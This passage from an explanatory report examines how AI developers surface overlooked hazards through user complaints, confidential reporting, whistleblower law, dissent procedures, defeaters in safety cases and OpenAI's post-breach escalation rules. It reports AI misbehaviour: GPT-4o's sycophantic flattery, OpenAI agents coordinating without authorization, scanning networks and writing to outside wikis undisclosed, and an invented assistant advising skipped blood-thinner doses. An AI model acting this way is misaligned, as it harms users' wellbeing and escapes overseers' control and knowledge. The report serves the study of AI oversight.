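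The percentages are also approximate. Yu and colleagues stopped collecting benchmarks when new ones showed no new patterns. This is a good way to find the full variety of tests, but not to measure how common each kind is. They describe their counts as "indicative trends".

Sycophancy shows how a risk can change categories. Yu and colleagues classify its discovery by Perez and colleagues under unknown unknowns. By April 2025 it was a documented risk with published tests, but OpenAI released its update without running one. A company can therefore have an unknown known even when a good benchmark exists, if nobody there uses it.

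### Test scores and real use

Records of real conversations can help developers interpret their test results. Benchmarks often report how often a model refuses harmful requests, but a low refusal rate matters more if users make such requests often. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does *not* refuse by how common those requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, this gives:

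| Category | Refusal rate in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Estimated harmful answers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The model refuses violent and sexual requests at similar rates, but users would get nearly ten times as many harmful answers to the sexual ones. The estimates don't account for severity, so they don't show that sexual content is the biggest danger. One bad answer about self-harm can lead to a death. WildChat's users are also not typical, because they got free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers record their conversations.

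Yu and colleagues also tested newer models on conversations with American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. But the researchers assumed that about twenty times as many teenagers use ChatGPT as Claude, so they estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's model was about 14 times as great. This estimate also depends on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such advice, and it does not measure actual injuries.

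Both exercises use data about what people ask rather than reports of what went wrong, so they can't show how many user-reported hazards would have shown up in release tests. To find out, a company could take all the serious complaints from one month and check whether any release test had covered each problem. OpenAI did something like this for a single problem when it explained why it had missed the sycophancy.

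### The case against relying on user reports

Some companies argue that they need the public's help to find problems. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi as saying in 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The GPT-4o update supports his claim, since users found in a weekend what OpenAI's review had missed. But the update also exposed users to a model that encouraged rash decisions, which OpenAI can't undo by restoring an earlier version.

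The number of reports is a problem. If 1 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users sent in a report, OpenAI would receive 50,000 a week. Reading each for five minutes would take about 4,200 hours, a full week's work for just over 100 people. A language model could sort them much faster, but it might share the faults users report. For instance, a sycophantic model might not classify a complaint about flattery as serious.

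Many of the reports would be duplicates, especially after one example had become famous. Merging them saves time, but the label staff give the merged reports can hide important differences. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which prompts labeled "violent wrongdoing" included both practical planning and fictional role-play. The number of reports is also a poor guide to how common a problem is, because it depends on publicity and how easy it is to complain.

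A more basic weakness of user reports is that the people a model harms most may be the least likely to report it. Someone who has come to rely on a chatbot for affection, or whose false beliefs it has confirmed, may be happy with it. For these hazards, testing before release can work better than user reports, but only if someone has thought of the hazard.

To investigate a report, a company often has to read the whole conversation. OpenAI says that one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The conversations that matter most for safety can therefore also be the most private, and they may contain details about relatives or colleagues who never agreed to share them. A company can ask the user who reported a problem for permission to read the conversation, but that does not help it find users who had a problem and didn't report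 it.

Finally, many reports are wrong. People misremember, edit screenshots, or blame the model for their own mistakes. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5 percent of the security reports the project had received that year described real vulnerabilities. About 20 percent appeared to be worthless text written by AI. In January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

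Security reports are fairly easy to check, because an engineer can try the attack and see if it works. Complaints about a model's answers are harder to check, because the model may answer differently each time, so failing to reproduce a bad answer once proves very little. If a model gives a bad answer to a question 5 percent of the time, an engineer who asks once will probably see nothing wrong. Asking 60 times gives a 95 percent chance of seeing the bad answer at least once, and software can do that in minutes.

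## Getting held knowledge into the analysis

After an engineer has reproduced a user's complaint, somebody still has to add it to the risk analysis for the next release. How to do that depends on why the knowledge was left out. Searching old records can recover a warning that people forgot, but not one that an employee was afraid to write down. Protecting the employee does not help if the manager who reads the warning demands more proof.

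### Searching for forgotten accidents

In 2013, Nicola Paltrinieri and colleagues, who study safety in the chemical industry, published DyPASI (Dynamic Procedure for Atypical Scenarios Identification), a method for finding accidents that people elsewhere already know about. An *atypical* scenario is one that ordinary hazard identification misses because it does not match what analysts expect. The researchers had studied the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot as an example. A petrol tank there overflowed for about forty minutes before the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people. The depot's safety report had considered pools of burning fuel, but not an explosion in the open air.

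The method builds on the *bow-tie*, a diagram with a loss of control in the middle, such as petrol escaping from a tank. Causes lead in from the left and consequences lead out to the right, and analysts mark the barriers that should interrupt each path. For a depot like Buncefield, the steps would go like this:

1. Analysts draw the ordinary bow-tie. A stuck gauge leads to an overflow, and the overflow leads to a pool fire.
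2. They search accident databases, near-miss reports and research for the same substance, equipment and type of site. Before 2005, this would have turned up the explosions at Newark and St Herblain.
3. They enter the results in a register and rank them by how closely they resemble the site and how bad the outcome was. Newark would rank high, because the vapour there also came from an overfilled petrol tank.
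4. They turn the highest-ranked results into chains of cause and effect and add them to the bow-tie. Petrol pours down the side of the tank, breaks into droplets, evaporates into a low cloud, reaches something that ignites it, and explodes.
5. They choose barriers for the new path, such as gas detectors around the tank.

The register also lists separate incidents together, so analysts can compare them. Nobody seems to have compared the three cases in which Transocean crews were slow to notice that a well was flowing.

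The evidence for DyPASI is mostly retrospective. People who know about Buncefield also know which old accidents to look for, but a search in 2004 would have returned many other accidents too. A fairer test would give analysts only the information available before an accident they had never heard of, and see how high they ranked the right scenario in their register. Finding the scenario would not have been enough at Buncefield, because the depot would still have had to test its equipment. The tank's gauge had stuck, and the switch that should have stopped the filling did not work. The ordinary bow-tie already relied on both. Knowing that the vapour could explode would have given the depot a much stronger reason to test the switch.

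### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's pilots.

The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report such incidents, but few wanted to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the work to NASA, which had no power to punish them. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System still works much the same way. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends a report with a detachable strip that carries their name. Experienced analysts read the report and may call the sender with questions. NASA then stamps the strip,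 returns it as proof of the report, and keeps no record of the name. If the analysts see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

The FAA also gives people an incentive to report. It will not use a report against its sender. If it learns of a violation some other way, it waives the penalty as long as the sender reported within ten days and the violation was unintentional and did not involve an accident or a crime.

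By the mid-2020s NASA had received about two million reports and was receiving roughly 100,000 a year. This shows that people will report their own mistakes under the right terms. It is harder to show that the reports prevent accidents. American airlines became far safer over the same decades, but they also got better aircraft, training and warning systems. NASA cautions against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose what to report, and those who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report.

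An AI company could copy the analysts and the detachable strip more easily than the bargain. AI researchers have no licence that a regulator could suspend, so a promise not to suspend it would give them no reason to report. They are more likely to fear being disciplined by their employer, and the FAA's waiver does not protect pilots from that. Many US airlines have addressed this through separate agreements under which the company, the FAA and usually the union review reports together.

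### Whistleblower law in California and the EU

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a *catastrophic risk*. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates on the report, and inform directors every quarter.

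This part of the law covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors, or a salesperson who hears about a dangerous failure from a customer. The threshold is also high, and the testers who thought that GPT-4o "felt" slightly off could not have claimed that the model posed a catastrophic risk.

From 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the act. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. A company that dismisses someone who has made a report must prove that it had another reason. The European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. However, reports must concern a breach of law, which excludes serious hazards that are legal.

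The dispute over the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed points to another gap, in the rules for staff who work with outside organizations. Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing its policies "in real time" while Korbak worked with outside investigators on the Hugging Face breach. They ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with such organizations. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but its list does not include outside evaluators such as METR.

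Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that legal protection has limited effect. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Among the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 percent said they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the government often pays whistleblowers a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive offers a reward. They also do little about the fear of being viewed negatively, which Milliken and her colleagues found to be at least as common as fear of punishment.

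### Giving objections a written answer

Managers knew that somebody had asked for pictures of Columbia's wing, so confidentiality would not have got the pictures taken. The board that investigated the accident recommended moving some decisions from those managers to an independent technical authority. The authority would be funded directly by NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only the authority would grant waivers of technical requirements, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. The managers who needed the next launch could not then have downgraded the foam loss of October 2002 themselves.

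NASA set up a version of this authority and soon reorganized it, giving much of the work to chief engineers who reported outside the project they were checking. NASA also adopted a formal dissent procedure. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and send the document to the next level of management, if necessary as far as NASA's administrator.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, refused to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the orbiter, the crew could wait on the space station for a rescue, so the launch put the vehicle at more risk than the crew. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections on the launch certificate and did not appeal. Discovery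 flew safely that July.

The safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right. But he had final authority, knew about the objection, and gave a reason for rejecting it, whereas the dispute on the night before Challenger's launch never reached the person with final authority. If Discovery had been lost, the cause would have been a knowingly accepted risk, not an unknown known.

AI companies have few positions like Scolese's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria from risk management. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure what companies promised in writing, and some may have done more or less than that.

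### Recording doubts as defeaters

In a safety case, authors can attach a written objection to the claim it threatens, where it is harder to lose than in a separate file. They call such an objection a *defeater*, meaning a reason why a claim may be false or the evidence for it may be inadequate. Suppose the safety case for the peroxide warehouse includes the claim that the generator will keep the chemicals cold during a power cut, with a successful load test as evidence. One defeater is that the generator stands in a flood plain, so the claim may be false. Another is that the generator has only been tested in dry weather, so the evidence may be inadequate even if the claim is true.

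Each defeater stays open until somebody refutes it, changes the system or the argument, or accepts the remaining doubt in writing. Whoever approves the case can therefore see what is unresolved. The 40 percent of hazards that BAE Systems left open on the Nimrod would have been hard to overlook if each one had been recorded as a defeater of the claim that the aircraft was safe.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on part of a safety case for an AI model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. If they are independent and each has a probability *p* of being right, the probability that the whole fragment holds is *p*⁷. To reach 95 percent, every component needs about 99.3 percent:

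0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If a single defeater reduces confidence in one component to 90 percent, the total falls to about 86 percent. The researchers largely concede that real components may not be independent and that nobody can measure confidence to a tenth of a percent. The calculation is more useful for deciding which doubts to resolve first. The researchers suggest considering how much a defeater would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to settle. They also recommend bringing in outsiders whose only job is to find flaws, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

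*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), proposes that the decision-makers who sign off write a statement of what they understand, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. The method also treats "felt unease" as a way to discover defeaters, which would have given the GPT-4o testers a way to record their impression. The researchers have tried the method on a fictional robotics company and a published argument about AI risk, but have not tested whether it reveals how much real decision-makers understand.

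In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI safety cases for mostly arguing that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until they retire the system. This matters for unknown knowns because much of what a laboratory knows, such as the messages between OpenAI's agents, comes from training, before there is a release to argue about.

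### Reports from outside the company

The AI Incident Database, a public collection begun in 2020, has recorded well over a thousand cases of harm or near-harm from AI, mostly taken from news reports. Analysts could use it for the second step of DyPASI. But it will not include a private conversation that never reached a journalist, and news stories seldom give the model version or the exact prompts an engineer would need. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one developer answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports, including those of other organizations, to identify risks. A more informative answer would name a hazard the developer had found this way.

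*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a system for disclosing flaws in AI models. Researchers would describe a flaw on a standard form, with the system's version and instructions for reproducing it. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and not to close their accounts. A shared centre would pass each report to every developer that might have the same flaw, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. Sharing reports this way would address what went wrong between United and TWA. It is encouraging that software security has had coordination centres since the 1980s, but bad tendencies in models often lack the definite fix that software flaws usually have.

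Without such a system, publicity sometimes prompts an organization to disclose what it knows. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found some 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. Within two weeks it had published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of worrying behaviour.

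A company can also look for problems that nobody has reported. OpenAI has models search past conversations, where users' settings permit it, for signs that a user's mood has soured, and then check whether ChatGPT caused it. Conversations with these signs are about twice as likely to contain behaviour that breaks the company's rules for its models. This method could find people who were upset but never complained, though it would probably miss users who enjoy the flattery that harms them.

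### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI admitted to weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings and began to write new rules. The table compares them with what went wrong:

| What happened | New rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team saw agents exchanging messages, but the security leaders did not know | Escalation triggers based on severity, covering behaviour such as unauthorized coordination between agents | Staff would no longer have to judge for themselves whether an odd habit matters |
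| 27 June: on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | For the most severe alerts, responders pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | The test would probably have stopped, but only if this alert had counted as most severe |
| 7 July: testing resumed | The rules specify who can approve a restart | One person is clearly responsible, but may still lack the missing information |

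The 30-minute rule shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to continue. The alert on 27 June was genuine, so nobody could have shown that it was false. The rule's weak point is how alerts are classified, since this one was only about agents scanning the network. In its August technical report, OpenAI described much of this as unfinished. It was still "developing" the triggers, and it said the protocol "will" define who must respond.

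Until then, the company's formal processes had mainly covered released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applied to externally deployed models and only in some cases to internal ones. In August, the company announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported a new internal process for raising safety issues. By November, the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

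The most ambitious change came on 28 September, when the company published guidelines for safety cases that staff should complete before starting or continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. This partly answers the objection that AI safety cases come too late. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the process. After the training team writes its case, another employee looks for flaws in it and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If staff find a new problem that could invalidate the case, they must begin a plan to pause all affected training.

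The two employees who e-mailed executives about poor monitoring were not raising an alert about a particular model, so the 30-minute rule would not have helped them. A dissent report might have, because the training team would have had to answer it in a document that the reviewers read. However, the guidelines also use performance reviews to hold the leader of a run accountable for its safety case and any incidents. That could make leaders more careful, or reluctant to call something an incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Nobody outside the company has yet shown that a dissent report stopped a run.

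OpenAI had already brought unexpected failures into its analysis before any of these rules. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a new model internally saw failures that its tests had not covered. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to the breach at Hugging Face.

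### From a complaint to a hazard log

An invented case shows what it takes to get one complaint into the risk analysis. A woman writes to the support desk of an AI company: "I've been asking your assistant about my dad's blood thinner for three weeks. At first it always said to ask his doctor. Yesterday it told me he could skip two doses before the dentist."

At this company, any complaint about medicine goes to a safety analyst as well as to customer support. The analyst keeps the woman's exact words, notes the model version, and asks for permission to read the conversation. The conversation confirms what she wrote.

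Next the analyst searches the last 90 days of complaints in every category, by meaning rather than by label, and finds 14 similar ones. Five are copies of one popular screenshot and count as a single case, which leaves 10 cases. Eight of those come from conversations that had lasted more than a week. This suggests that the model becomes less cautious about medicines as a conversation goes on, which is a more specific hazard than "bad medical advice".

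An engineer tests the idea by asking about medicines in 200 new conversations and 200 simulated long ones. The model gives dangerous advice in none of the new conversations and in six of the long ones, or 3 percent. If new conversations had the same 3 percent rate, the chance of seeing no dangerous advice in 200 of them would be 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent, so conversation length almost certainly matters.

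The company's safety case claims that the assistant refers questions about prescribed medicines to a clinician. The evidence is a test of 2,000 questions, each in a fresh conversation. The complaint doesn't show that anybody scored the test wrongly. It shows that the test left out the conditions in which the model fails, so the analyst records a defeater against the evidence. The finished entry looks like this:

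| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | In long conversations, the assistant advises changing prescribed medicines without a clinician |
| Source | User complaint, 3 March; nine similar cases |
| Evidence | 6 failures in 200 long conversations, 0 in 200 new ones |
| Owner | Head of health safety, who can delay a release |
| Claim weakened | "The assistant refers medicine questions to a clinician" |
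| Defeater | All 2,000 test questions came from new conversations; open |
| Decision, 12 March | Repeat the medical instructions in every session now; hold the next version until it passes 600 long conversations without a failure |
| Dissent | The analyst wanted to switch off medical advice in long conversations; the owner replied that users would turn to worse sources |
| Review | 12 April, or after any report of injury |

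If the true failure rate were 0.5 percent, the chance of 600 conversations without a failure would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so a clean result would be fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. The owner may still have been wrong to leave the current version in use. But if someone is hurt, investigators will find that the owner knew of the hazard, and they will learn what the analyst proposed and why the owner refused.

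### When a channel becomes paperwork

Every remedy here adds forms, and the Nimrod already had many. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what the organization has already decided. A dissent report can also become a formality if the same colleague writes it every month, the team answers with standard phrases, and the reviewers stop reading both the reports and the replies. More channels can make things worse, because a manager can point to a completed form as proof that the company listens.

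Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence and others considered and rejected Haddon-Cave's idea of "Risk Cases". In any case, changing the title would not have made QinetiQ read the reports.

The number of reports a channel receives is weak evidence of whether it works. The number that changed a test, a log entry or a decision is a better measure, but it can mislead in a small sample. If 1 in 200 concerns is real, as in the earlier example of 5 in 1,000, a good channel has about a 61 percent chance of finding no real concerns in its first 100 reports. A company can learn more by testing the channel directly. It could have someone submit a realistic report of a known hazard through the ordinary support desk and measure how long the report takes to reach the hazard's owner. Patrick Wardle's report about ChatGPT, which stalled until he contacted people he knew, was an accidental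 test of this kind.

### What a claim of completeness can mean

Safety documents sometimes state that analysts have identified all the hazards. Nobody can know that, but a company can say where it looked. For example:

*Between 1 and 28 February we searched 90 days of user complaints, all incident records since last May and the public incident databases. We interviewed 40 people who train, test or support the model, and offered each a confidential way to add to their answers. Three declined. We did not search contractors' records. Seven defeaters remain open.*

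A reader can check and criticize this statement, for instance by asking what the contractors might know. When Stelling and colleagues examined AI companies' policies, few companies had promised to provide a statement like this, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

Analysts can sometimes estimate how many hazards a search has missed. Suppose two teams look for hazards independently. The first finds 40, the second finds 30, and 24 hazards are on both lists. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 percent. If it found the same share of all hazards, its 30 are 60 percent of the total, which is therefore 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many of the next catch are marked.

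The estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams' searches are independent. Withheld knowledge violates both assumptions. If everyone is afraid to mention a hazard, it will be on neither list, and the estimate will be the same as if the hazard did not exist. The company can compare what people say under their own names with what they add in confidence. If the confidential answers contain new hazards, some people had been keeping quiet. If they do not, people may have nothing to add, or they may not trust the promise of confidentiality.
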